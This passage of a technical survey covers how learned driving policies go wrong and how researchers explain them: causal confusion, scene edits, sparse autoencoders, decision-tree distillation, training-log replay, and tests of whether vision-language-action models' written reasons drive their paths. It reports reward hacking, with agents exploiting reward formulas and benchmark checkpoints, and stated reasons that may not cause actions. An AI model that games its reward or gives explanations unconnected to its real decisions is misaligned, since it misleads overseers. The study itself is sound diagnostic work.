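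Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the right action as its cause. A typical symptom is that extra information makes driving worse. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which policies trained by imitation drove from overhead images, with or without the car's recent path. The policy with the path predicted the expert's recorded actions better, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38). The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it for a while. The result is consistent with causal confusion, but it doesn't establish which part of the input the policy relied on, and the collision counts varied widely.

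De Haan and colleagues' remedy is itself a form of intervention. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then let it act on different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this method separated the true causes from the distractions within tens of trial runs. It also clearly raised the scores of imitation-trained policies in three Atari games, including the driving games *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. They left realistic driving to future work.

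### The biases of PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 by editing its list of objects. The planner learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and scored 74.7 on one CARLA benchmark, slightly above the expert's 73. No one would have expected the results of the edits from that score.

| Change to the scene | What PlanT 2.0 planned | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
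| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or beside the road | To swerve as if they blocked its own lane | Training roadworks varied too little |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | To drive on towards the sign | Training roadworks always had cones |
| Own car turned by 10 to 15 degrees, with oncoming traffic | To speed up to normal driving | The expert turned out only when the road was free |
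| Own car moved to within 6 metres of a parked car about to pull out | To drive at 36 km/h, into the other car | Cars in the training data never pulled out so late |
| Own car moved close to an obstacle | A lane change too gentle to avoid it | The expert always changed lanes in the same way |

The error with the turned car closely resembles the one with the brake light. The expert pulled out to overtake because the road was clear, but PlanT 2.0 treats its own angle as a sign that the road is clear. Once the car has begun to overtake, the planner no longer responds properly to oncoming traffic.

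PlanT 2.0 slows down before the parked car has moved, a bad habit that a passenger might mistake for careful anticipation. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the planner recognises the scenario from the arrangement of parked cars, which is unique in CARLA. The simulator uses the approaching vehicle's speed to time when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delays it. PlanT 2.0 then comes closer to the car than the expert ever did and accelerates.

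Removing an input did not solve every problem either. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed because including it made driving worse in early trials, apparently through causal confusion. The model seems to infer its speed from the speed limit instead. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit, the model planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian, as if the car had been going faster.

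These edits show that the faults exist, but not how common they are. The test with the turned car covered four scenarios, and the one with the parked car used a single recorded moment. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied training data but have not yet retrained the planner on it to confirm the causes.

### Which causes carry over to reinforcement learning

Trial and error should remove many of the faults that come from copying a flawless expert. An RL agent that waited for its own brake light to come on before braking would hit pedestrians and lose reward. An agent that sometimes turned out into oncoming traffic during training would learn that its own angle doesn't indicate whether the road is clear.

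An RL agent can still learn misleading correlations built into its training world. If every set of roadworks in the simulator has cones, the agent can learn to avoid cones and ignore the sign. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that has met heavy traffic only by day and light traffic only at night. It may link darkness with an empty road and fail on a busy night. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar result from the game *CoinRun*, where the coin was always on the right and RL agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

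*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) searches for such faults in RL agents. It selects moments with a higher value than any the agent could reach in the next step, because decisions there often bring a large reward. It then forces one feature of the scene to an unusual value and lets the agent continue. The agent might do poorly only because the altered task is harder, so the method also trains policies that each use a different subset of the features. If one of these policies does much better in the same altered scene, the original agent was probably relying on a misleading feature.

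This comparison would strengthen many of the scene edits in driving research, which usually lack such a baseline. But Gajcin and Dusparic tried the method only in a taxi game and a simple traffic grid. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so 20 features give more than a million. An engineer working on a real driving agent would have to choose which subsets to try.

#### Reward loopholes

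Unlike plain imitation, RL can also produce bad habits through reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper attributes some cases to a flawed reward formula and others to gaps or bugs in the training environment, and notes that the two causes overlap.

Roach's habit of waiting at green lights came from its reward formula. Jaeger and colleagues report that many copies of the agent eventually stopped waiting, but that the final policy still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to arrive when they next turned red. A test that only counted cars stopped at green lights would have missed this slow approach. CaRL removes the incentive by rewarding only progress along the route.

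Large driving models have similar problems when trained with RL on a benchmark score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at three and five seconds. A model could earn full marks for a path that swerves at four seconds, so the researchers trained on a version of the score that checks the path every second. They also replaced a rule that counted only the best match among the rated paths, since a model could exploit it by always aiming for the easiest one.

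Such loopholes are often visible in the reward formula, so an engineer can look for them before training a network. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications on RL for driving and found several recurring problems.

### Features inside driving models

Editing scenes mostly finds the faults that somebody thought of testing. Two studies from 2026 instead try to list what a driving network represents, using sparse autoencoders. Both start from the observation that a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's internal vector $x$ as a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary:

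$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(Wx, k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

The matrix $W$ gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Each column of $D$ is a feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal space. One moment of driving might become 0.8 of one feature plus 0.3 of another. Training makes the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. People have to work out afterwards what the features mean, usually by looking at the scenes that activate them most. They can then raise or remove a feature, pass the altered vector on through the network and see whether the planned path changes.

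Dictionaries for language models often have many times more entries than the vector has numbers. The dictionaries for driving have been small so far, with 384 entries in one study and 256 in the main version of the other.

#### A planner trained on recorded driving

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner they had trained by imitation on 250,000 samples of recorded Waymo driving. The planner receives a front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command (left, right or straight). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

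Many of the features fell into four groups whose members tend to be active together. The groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. They identified the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but this is less impressive given that the command is one of the planner's inputs and enters directly into the vector that the autoencoder analyses. When the researchers combined each image with different commands and motion histories, the command and the history together accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14 per cent by itself and a further 18.5 per cent in combination with the other two.

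To find features that depend on what the camera shows, researchers used an image-editing program to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop and strongly changed a few features.

When features were raised one at a time, the one with the best control over braking increased it by 0.7 standard deviations, in the same direction in all 64 scenes tested. About 72 per cent of its measured effect was on braking, and the rest was on other properties such as curvature and acceleration. An engineer could therefore use it to make the planner brake harder, but there would be side effects.

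Finding dangerous habits depends on whether the features that respond to a hazard also cause braking, and the link between the two was weak. Among the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the direction of the response matched the effect on braking in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the hazard explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. A feature that becomes active when a pedestrian appears is therefore poor evidence that the planner will brake. Gagvani and colleagues also note that every test was open-loop, so they don't know how these changes would affect a moving car.

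#### Models that score candidate paths

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) analysed GTRS and iPad, two models that learned from recordings to score candidate paths for progress, collisions and rule-following. They classify this kind of training as offline RL because a model can learn from paths the recorded driver did not take. Neither model learned by driving and receiving rewards, so the results are weak evidence about agents like CaRL.

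Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead, and they replaced each with its average value to measure its effect on the scores. One of them clearly affected GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights. They explain that a car close ahead often means a junction or a queue at a light, so the model has learned to use the car as a clue. Relying on this clue could be dangerous at a red light with no other car around. They did not test this case, for example by removing the car from the scene and leaving the light red.

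Removing the rear camera image from iPad's input changed none of the features, a result that can be interpreted without a dictionary. The model apparently ignores what is behind the car, which could matter a great deal in a lane change.

They then tried to repair GTRS by setting three features to zero. One feature harmed several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| GTRS on recorded test scenes (1 is best) | Before | Three features removed |
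|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Most of the scores improved, but progress fell by 0.10. The repaired model drives more cautiously, and it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from correcting a specific mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three removed features represent or report the effect of removing three others instead.

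The gain is also hard to judge because the autoencoder itself changes the driving. GTRS scored 0.524 without one. With autoencoders of the same type but different sizes, and no features removed, it scored from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider range than the 0.097 gained by the repair.

### Faults that a search can miss

A search that finds no dangerous habit does not show that none exists. Suppose one in every hundred scenes from a generator would reveal a fault. An engineer who looked at 16 random scenes, the number shown for the pedestrian agent, would miss it with probability

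$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85.$$

Looking at more scenes helps only if the generator can produce the dangerous one. Gerstenecker and colleagues' edits are similarly limited. Their list of objects leaves out fences, so the edits would not have revealed a fault involving fences. They noticed that fault only because the car kept hitting fences in test drives.

Sparse autoencoders don't give a complete inventory either. Motzkus and Bernhard write that it is generally not feasible to assign a clear meaning to every feature. Their chosen dictionary reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in GTRS's internal vector, but using the rebuilt vector lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The missing half per cent evidently contained something that mattered for driving, which a list of the features would leave out.

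Rare hazards are the hardest to find this way. When Gagvani and colleagues grouped their 384 features, they left out 125 that were active in fewer than one in 200 scenes, because these gave too little data for reliable correlations. If the planner has a feature for a child running out from behind a bus, it was probably left out.

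## Can a decision be traced to simple rules or to past training?

Even with a list of a network's internal features, a person still has to work out how they combine into an action. Engineers can instead copy the network's behaviour into something short enough to read. This is a form of policy distillation, which Xing and colleagues used to get clearer saliency maps. The copy can also be a different kind of program, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. For example, one path through a tree might end in braking if the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and moving slower than we are.

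A decision tree's questions are readable only if people can understand its inputs. A question about the brightness of one pixel would not explain a decision. A tree for CaRL would therefore need another program to convert the bird's-eye image into distances and speeds.

### From network to tree

The simplest method is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. Like any policy trained by imitation, the tree can then drift into situations missing from the recordings. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which avoids this by letting the tree act during training. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, the latest tree acts in each round, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the tree reached. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. At the end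 it keeps the tree that performed best.

A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER favours situations where a wrong action is costly. It draws each situation $s$ for the next tree's training data with a weight of

$$w(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

the gap between the network's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. Suppose that on an empty road the Q-values for accelerating, coasting and braking are 12, 11.5 and 11 (all numbers here are invented). The network takes the best action, so $V$ is 12 and the weight is 1. With a pedestrian ahead, the Q-values are −190, −40 and 10, and the weight is 200. The tree's few questions will then mostly go to telling these situations apart.

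Engineers can judge the copy $T$ by how often it agrees with the network,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(T(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\big),$$

and by how well it drives in a closed-loop test. They need both measures. If a pedestrian is in the way in 3 of every 1,000 moments, a tree that ignores pedestrians and otherwise copies the network perfectly has an agreement of 99.7 per cent. A closed-loop test with pedestrians would expose it at once. Good driving doesn't prove agreement either, because the copy may drive well in its own way.

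Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *MSVIPER*, measured how much performance is lost when decision trees copy RL agents that steer small robots among people and obstacles. They compared ordinary VIPER with their own version, which collects examples from several kinds of scene. A node in the table is either a question or a final action.

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | Tree from several kinds of scene |
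|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles: reward per step | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Avoiding obstacles: nodes | – | 2,651 | 411 |
| Finding and following a person: reward per step | 0.464 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| Finding and following a person: nodes | – | 2,073 | 1,681 |

The better tree matched the network on obstacle avoidance but earned only 41 per cent of the network's reward on the harder task, so it had not captured what the network had learned there.

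Even a successful tree may be too large to understand. The tree with 411 nodes has a depth of 16, so a person can explain any single action with at most 16 questions and answers, but understanding the whole policy is harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER's trees in general: a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

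### When the tree does the driving

An engineer can run the decision tree in the car instead of the network. Any proof about the tree then applies to the program that drives the car.

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) trained a network by RL to keep safety distances and then extracted a decision tree from it. Fraunhofer IIS, where they developed the method, describes the task in *AI framework for autonomous systems* as overtaking several vehicles, for example on a motorway, where the car in front may also pull out to overtake. The agent has to find the right moment to change lanes.

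To check the tree, the researchers translate it into logical formulas, along with the motion of the cars and the definition of an accident. A program called a solver then searches for any situation $s$, action $a$ and next situation $s'$ that satisfy

$$\text{Tree}(s,a)\ \wedge\ \text{Motion}(s,a,s')\ \wedge\ \text{Accident}(s'),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". If no such combination exists, the tree cannot cause an accident in the modelled world.

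Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision tree triggers a move into the left lane whenever the next car behind in that lane is at least 30 metres away and approaching at no more than 5 metres per second. The lane change takes four seconds, and the model assumes that the other car keeps its speed. That car can gain at most 20 metres, so the solver finds no accident. If the rule allowed 10 metres per second, the solver would return a counterexample in which a car 30 metres back closes the gap in three seconds, before the lane change is finished. The counterexample gives engineers a specific case to fix, which a saliency map does not.

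The proof is only as reliable as the model, though. If the car behind approaches at 5 metres per second and accelerates by 2 metres per second squared, it gains 36 metres in four seconds and hits a car that obeyed the "safe" rule. Schmidt and colleagues' own proof holds for linearised dynamics, which approximate the real equations of motion with straight-line relationships. The approximation is least accurate in violent manoeuvres, where a car may skid. The proof also assumes the positions of the other vehicles are known, so it doesn't cover errors in perception.

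Schmidt and colleagues report that the tree was safer than the network it was extracted from. According to Fraunhofer IIS, they added three safety measures to the extraction step, which could explain the improvement. The added safety is good if the tree does the driving, but it also means that the tree departs from the network in at least some dangerous situations, so it would be a misleading guide to what the network does there.

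A decision tree is also easy to repair. When some of Roth and colleagues' robots froze among obstacles, the researchers used a program to find every path in the tree that ended in "stop" even though the nearby obstacles were stationary, and changed the action to "turn". Together with edits to reduce swaying, this cut freezing and swaying by up to 95 per cent without retraining.

A very small decision tree may fit into the kind of software that carmakers already use. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, trained networks with PPO to choose a simulated car's gear from its speed, engine speed and accelerator position. They ran each network on 100 values of each input, a million combinations, and fitted trees to the outputs. The table compares one network and its depth-three tree with the simulator's existing gear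 program. A fault means the car strayed too far from a prescribed speed, and the test allows ten faults.

| | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| RL network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with a depth of three | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing gear program | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only about 27 per cent of the network's fuel saving over the existing program, though it followed the prescribed speed better. Laflamme and colleagues picked this tree because it was the smallest to beat the existing program, so it isn't typical of trees this size. Across 34 networks, the trees reliably matched the fuel economy of the networks they copied only at depths of about nine or more. A tree of depth nine can contain up to 511 questions.

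The small tree has seven questions: two about speed, four about engine speed and one about the pedal. These divide the inputs into

$$(2+1)\times(4+1)\times(1+1) = 30$$

boxes, so an engineer can print the entire policy as a table of 30 gears and check every entry.

#### Jerky control

Gears come in whole numbers, but steering does not. A tree gives the same output for every situation that ends at the same leaf, so a tree that steers can only jump between fixed angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, show the effect on a much simpler task than driving, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They copied an RL network into a tree with a depth of seven. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, but it kept switching the direction of the force, where the network had applied it smoothly. In a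 car, this could mean uncomfortable steering and extra wear. (The paper's figure for how far the pole swung, about 0.5 radians each way, cannot be right, because a run fails beyond 0.2095.)

The "physics-aware" part of the method helped keep the tree small. An ordinary tree asks about one input at a time, but whether a pole is about to fall depends on both its angle $\theta$ and how fast it is tilting, $\dot\theta$. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore gave the tree a combined input,

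$$P = \theta + K_d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $K_d$ is a fixed number. A driving tree could use time to collision in the same way. One question about whether a collision is less than two seconds away can replace a long series of questions about distance and speed.

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) offers a way to avoid jumps between fixed actions by using trees that end in small linear formulas. A leaf could, for example, set the steering in proportion to the car's distance from the lane centre. The paper also trains these trees directly with RL instead of copying a neural network, so there is no copy to check for faithfulness.

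### When the tree only describes the network

If the network stays in the car and the tree is used to explain it, every difference between them is an error in the explanation. In Laflamme and colleagues' table, for example, one rule selects fifth gear when the car is travelling faster than 39.54 km/h, the engine is above 3,667 revolutions per minute and the pedal is at most half pressed. Fifth gear is an odd choice at high speed, and the tree does shift down during the test drive, while the network stays in eighth on the same drive.

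Someone using the table to understand the network would have wrongly concluded from this entry that the network has a fault. If the table itself drives the car, the entry is a real fault, and an engineer can correct it by changing a 5 to an 8.

Differences between the tree and the network are hardest to find in rare situations. Laflamme and colleagues could compare the two on a fine grid with three inputs, but an equally fine grid with 20 inputs would have $10^{40}$ points. An engineer would have to rely on samples, and a sample of ordinary driving contains few emergencies. A proof that the tree never hits anyone would also not apply to the network, which may act differently in a situation where that causes a collision.

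Two decision trees fitted to the same network can suggest different explanations. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes a PPO agent that drives among randomly walking pedestrians, using 64 laser beams covering the 180 degrees ahead. The researchers fitted trees to 200,000 samples in two ways, one conventional and one based on the advantage of each action, and marked the five beams most important to each tree. Both trees relied on beams pointing at pedestrians or kerbs, but the advantage-based tree focused more on obstacles ahead.

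The paper calls the second result more meaningful. A more meaningful result is more plausible, but the network may still have relied on the beams that the first tree used. To find out, an engineer would have to change individual beam readings and see whether the network's action changes.

Weighting by advantage can actually make a copy less faithful. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train a simple linear policy $\pi_I$ to copy an expert $\pi_E$ by maximising

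$$\mathbb{E}\big(A^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big) - \eta\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_I(a\mid s) - \pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2.$$

The first term, the advantage term, rewards actions that the expert's Q-values rate highly, and the second rewards choosing the same action as the expert. The number $\eta$ sets the balance between them. The method was tested on balancing a pole, getting a car out of a valley and trading a financial asset, but not on driving in traffic. For the pole, where many of the 100 possible actions had identical effects, the advantage term gave better and steadier results than imitation alone.

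Passing a box in the road on the left or the right may be equally good. A copy of the network that mostly follows the advantage could pass on the left where the network passes on the right. It would lose no reward but would wrongly predict where the car goes. Yang and colleagues' saliency masks had the same problem when they preserved the reward instead of the action.

### Replaying the training log

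Rules can describe what an agent does, but not why it learned to do it. Jaeger and colleagues traced Roach's habit of waiting at green lights to its reward formula. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces individual decisions to individual events in training.

They can do this because their agent uses a table instead of a neural network. The table stores a Q-value for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Seven coarse features define a situation: the car's speed, its steering, its position in the lane, the direction of the route, and the type, distance and position of an object ahead. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedal.

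Training is mostly trial and error in CARLA, with demonstrations and some interventions by a rule-based teacher. After each action, the program updates one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

If the drive has ended, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. The step size $\alpha$ is $n^{-0.6}$ at the $n$-th update of an entry, so later experiences change the entry less. The reward is mainly the distance covered. Leaving the road subtracts 100 points and ends the drive, while lesser faults, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian or touching the edge of the lane, subtract one point.

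Irfan and colleagues logged every update and labelled those with a collision, a road departure or a lesser fault as bad experiences. They rebuilt the table from the log in three ways. The full replay uses every update and reproduces the trained agent exactly. "Skip" leaves out the bad experiences. "Neutralize" keeps them but cancels their penalties, so the agent still learns that leaving the road ends the drive, but not that it loses 100 points.

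The agent trained in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table. The replays changed only the stage in question. Each policy then drove from 40 new starting positions.

| Training stage | Full | Skip | Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

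*Drives that reached the goal, out of 40*

Neither altered agent ever reached the goal in the full task, a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. In the loop and pedestrian stages, cancelling the penalties did more harm than deleting the experiences. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalties deter the agent from dangerous actions. An action that touches the edge of the road may also gain some distance, so it can look attractive in the log without the penalty.

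In the full task, the bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates in the final 1,200 episodes, the part of the log that the researchers altered. Removing that many updates might damage a policy regardless of what they contained, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not delete an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. Half of the stages also showed almost no effect.

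### One road departure in episode 435

To explain a single decision, Irfan and colleagues ask why the agent took one action rather than another. They take the alternative action from a drive in which an altered agent failed. In the last two seconds of that drive, they find the last moment when the full agent would have acted differently from the altered one. They then search for the smallest group of bad experiences that changes the full agent's choice when they delete the group or cancel its penalties.

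In one such moment, the full agent prefers steering left and braking to driving straight with the throttle open. The search leads to a single update in training episode 435, when the agent drove straight in this situation and left the road. The update lowered the Q-value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53. The replays give these preferences for steering left and braking, measured as the difference between the two actions' Q-values.

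| Training log | Preference for left and brake | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Without the penalty for that road departure | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Without the road departure | −1.49 | Straight on with throttle |

The road departure therefore accounts for $6.14 - (-1.49) = 7.63$ points of preference. The penalty contributed $6.14 - 0.48 = 5.66$ of them, about three quarters. The other 1.97 came from the rest of the experience, including the end of the drive, after which the agent could earn nothing more. Without the penalty, the agent would still have narrowly preferred to brake.

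This one mistake lowered the value enough to change the agent's decision, but dozens of earlier attempts had also shaped that value. A road departure gives a target of about −100, so a drop of 9.12 implies a step size of about 0.065. By the formula $n^{-0.6}$, the agent reaches that step size at roughly the 95th update of the same entry.

For 46 of the 47 decisions that Irfan and colleagues examined, the search found a small group of bad experiences that, when deleted or neutralised, made the full agent choose the failing agent's action. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough. Deleting the same number of random bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice, but the researchers note that this is a weak control because distant entries of a table rarely affect each other. A stricter control deleted ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same situation. This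 changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so some decisions also depend on uneventful driving.

They also tested whether the decisions affect the outcome of the drive. An altered agent drove until the moment in question, and then the full agent took over. The full agent reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid cases, whereas the agent without the explaining experiences failed in all nine. In the six cases where the full agent failed, it took over only one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for a different choice to help.

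### From a table to a neural network

Many of the agent's choices in the full task are close. The median gap between its two best actions is 0.009, so a very small change to the log can reverse a choice. The preference of 6.14 in the worked example is far larger, so that case is more convincing than a typical one. Of the 47 decisions, four were exact ties that the program settled by the order of its action list. In five, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose.

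Most of the explained situations also lie off the agent's usual path. For each of the 140 failed drives behind the 47 decisions, the full agent drove from the same starting position, and it passed through the situation in question only 38 times. The explanations therefore mostly concern what the agent would have done after mistakes it didn't make itself. Seven coarse features also can't distinguish every situation, so the road departure in episode 435 may have happened in a different physical location from the decision it explains.

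A replay also differs from retraining because it keeps all the other experiences fixed. If the agent had not left the road in episode 435, its next drives would have been different, and it might have left the road at the same spot in episode 436. The replay shows how this particular log produced the decision. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so they can't tell whether an agent in another run would have learned the same lesson from similar mistakes.

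Exact replay depends on the table, where an update changes one entry directly and others only through later updates. In a neural network, one update changes weights that the policy uses in every situation, which also affects the experiences it collects next. For CaRL, finding the effect of one collision would mean repeating much of a 300-million-step training run, and doing so again for each other collision being investigated.

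Researchers therefore mostly estimate these effects for neural networks. To explain an action, one method that Irfan and colleagues cite compares the direction in which each stored experience pushed the network's weights with the direction that would make the action more likely. Irfan and colleagues suggest using their exact results to check these estimates. A researcher could apply an estimation method to the table-based agent and count how many of the 46 known groups the method finds.

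## Do a driving model's written reasons match what it does?

Researchers build decision trees and replay training logs to explain an agent from outside, but some large driving models write their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a reason for what the car should do (for example, slow down because the light ahead is red), and plans a path for the next few seconds. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 methods that put some form of reasoning between what a driving model observes and what it does. They found that the main advantage of written reasons is that people can read and check them. They also warned that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

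### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

NVIDIA introduced its driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. A vision-language network called Cosmos-Reason writes a short reason, and a decoder then plans 64 positions at intervals of a tenth of a second. With $o$ for the observations, $c$ for the reason and $\tau$ for the path, the model computes

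$$\pi(c, \tau \mid o) = \pi(c \mid o)\,\pi(\tau \mid c, o).$$

The reason comes first, so it can influence the path. But $o$ also appears in the last factor, so the decoder can plan from the images and motion without using the reason.

Training starts with imitation of recorded driving and of reasons that link something visible in the scene to a driving decision. RL then rewards good reasons (as judged by another AI model), good paths, and agreement between the two. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the agreement check translates both the reason and the path into a fixed set of driving actions and compares them. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that RL improved the quality of the reasons by 45 per cent and agreement by 37 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, because RL rewards both.

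A model can earn the agreement reward either by planning a path that follows its reason or by writing a reason that fits the path it would have planned anyway. For example, a network might write "stop" at every red light but plan each stop from the images alone. Its reasons and paths would agree at every red light, even though deleting the reasons would not change the paths.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, state that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had been trained only by imitation, and that its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, adds reinforcement learning. Tests of the released Alpamayo-R1 therefore cover only imitation training.

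### Replacing the reason

The most direct test of a written reason is to change it, keep the images and everything else the same, and see whether the model's path changes. Manalu and colleagues tested four models this way on recorded driving. They reversed the decision in the reason, replaced it with a decision from another scene, or deleted the text.

A network may react to any change in wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

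$$\Delta = D(\tau_{\text{edited}}, \tau_{\text{own}}) - D(\tau_{\text{paraphrase}}, \tau_{\text{own}}).$$

$D$ is the average distance between two planned paths, and $\tau_{\text{own}}$ is the path planned with the model's own reason. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, then $\Delta$ is 0.6 metres. The table gives $\Delta$ for three of the edits. For comparison, it also gives the change in the path when the researchers blanked the cameras.

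| Model | Training | Decision reversed | Decision from another scene | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Imitation | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | Imitation, then RL | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, as released | Imitation | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Imitation, then RL | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

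*ORION drove on a different set of scenes from the other three.*

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than reversing its meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded mainly to the meaning, but even reversing the stated decision had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its written reason changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The model apparently plans much the same path without the reason, but a false one can change the path. A correct reason may only repeat information already in the images.

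In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that inserted text affected the path ORION planned, but not through the text's meaning. They took a reason that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road in CARLA, the simulator that supplied ORION's training data. On average, this shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

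Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted reasons in these tests too. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason that mentioned a pedestrian, although the road was empty, the car travelled 14.9 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. With a reason that mentioned a car ahead, it travelled 20.1 metres less.

#### A conflicting result

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to reasons they inserted. They used one recorded scene of a car accelerating through a green light and inserted five contradictory reasons: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They also hid the camera images, the car's motion history or both.

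With images available, all five reasons led to nearly the same path in both Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving model trained by imitation and then RL. When the images were hidden, OpenREAD's five paths began to diverge, and they diverged further when its motion history was hidden too. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together in both cases. The inserted reasons also had almost no effect on the paths of two general-purpose vision-language models when images were available, and without images those paths broke down.

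Chembu and colleagues conclude that the written reasons don't affect the driving. For Alpamayo 1.5, the evidence from the other two studies is stronger. Manalu and colleagues tested the model on 349 real driving events in its usual input format, whereas the result from *CausalDriveBench* rests on curves from a single scene. It is also odd that the inserted sentence had no effect even when both the images and the motion history were removed. Perhaps the text never properly reached the path decoder in that set-up.

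Interpreting the large effects in CARLA requires caution for a different reason. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that simulated images weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text. They therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

### Removing the object that the reason names

To find out whether the object in the original reason mattered, the researcher has to remove the object itself, as in the tests of attention weights, instead of only editing the sentence. The model then has to write a new reason and plan a new path.

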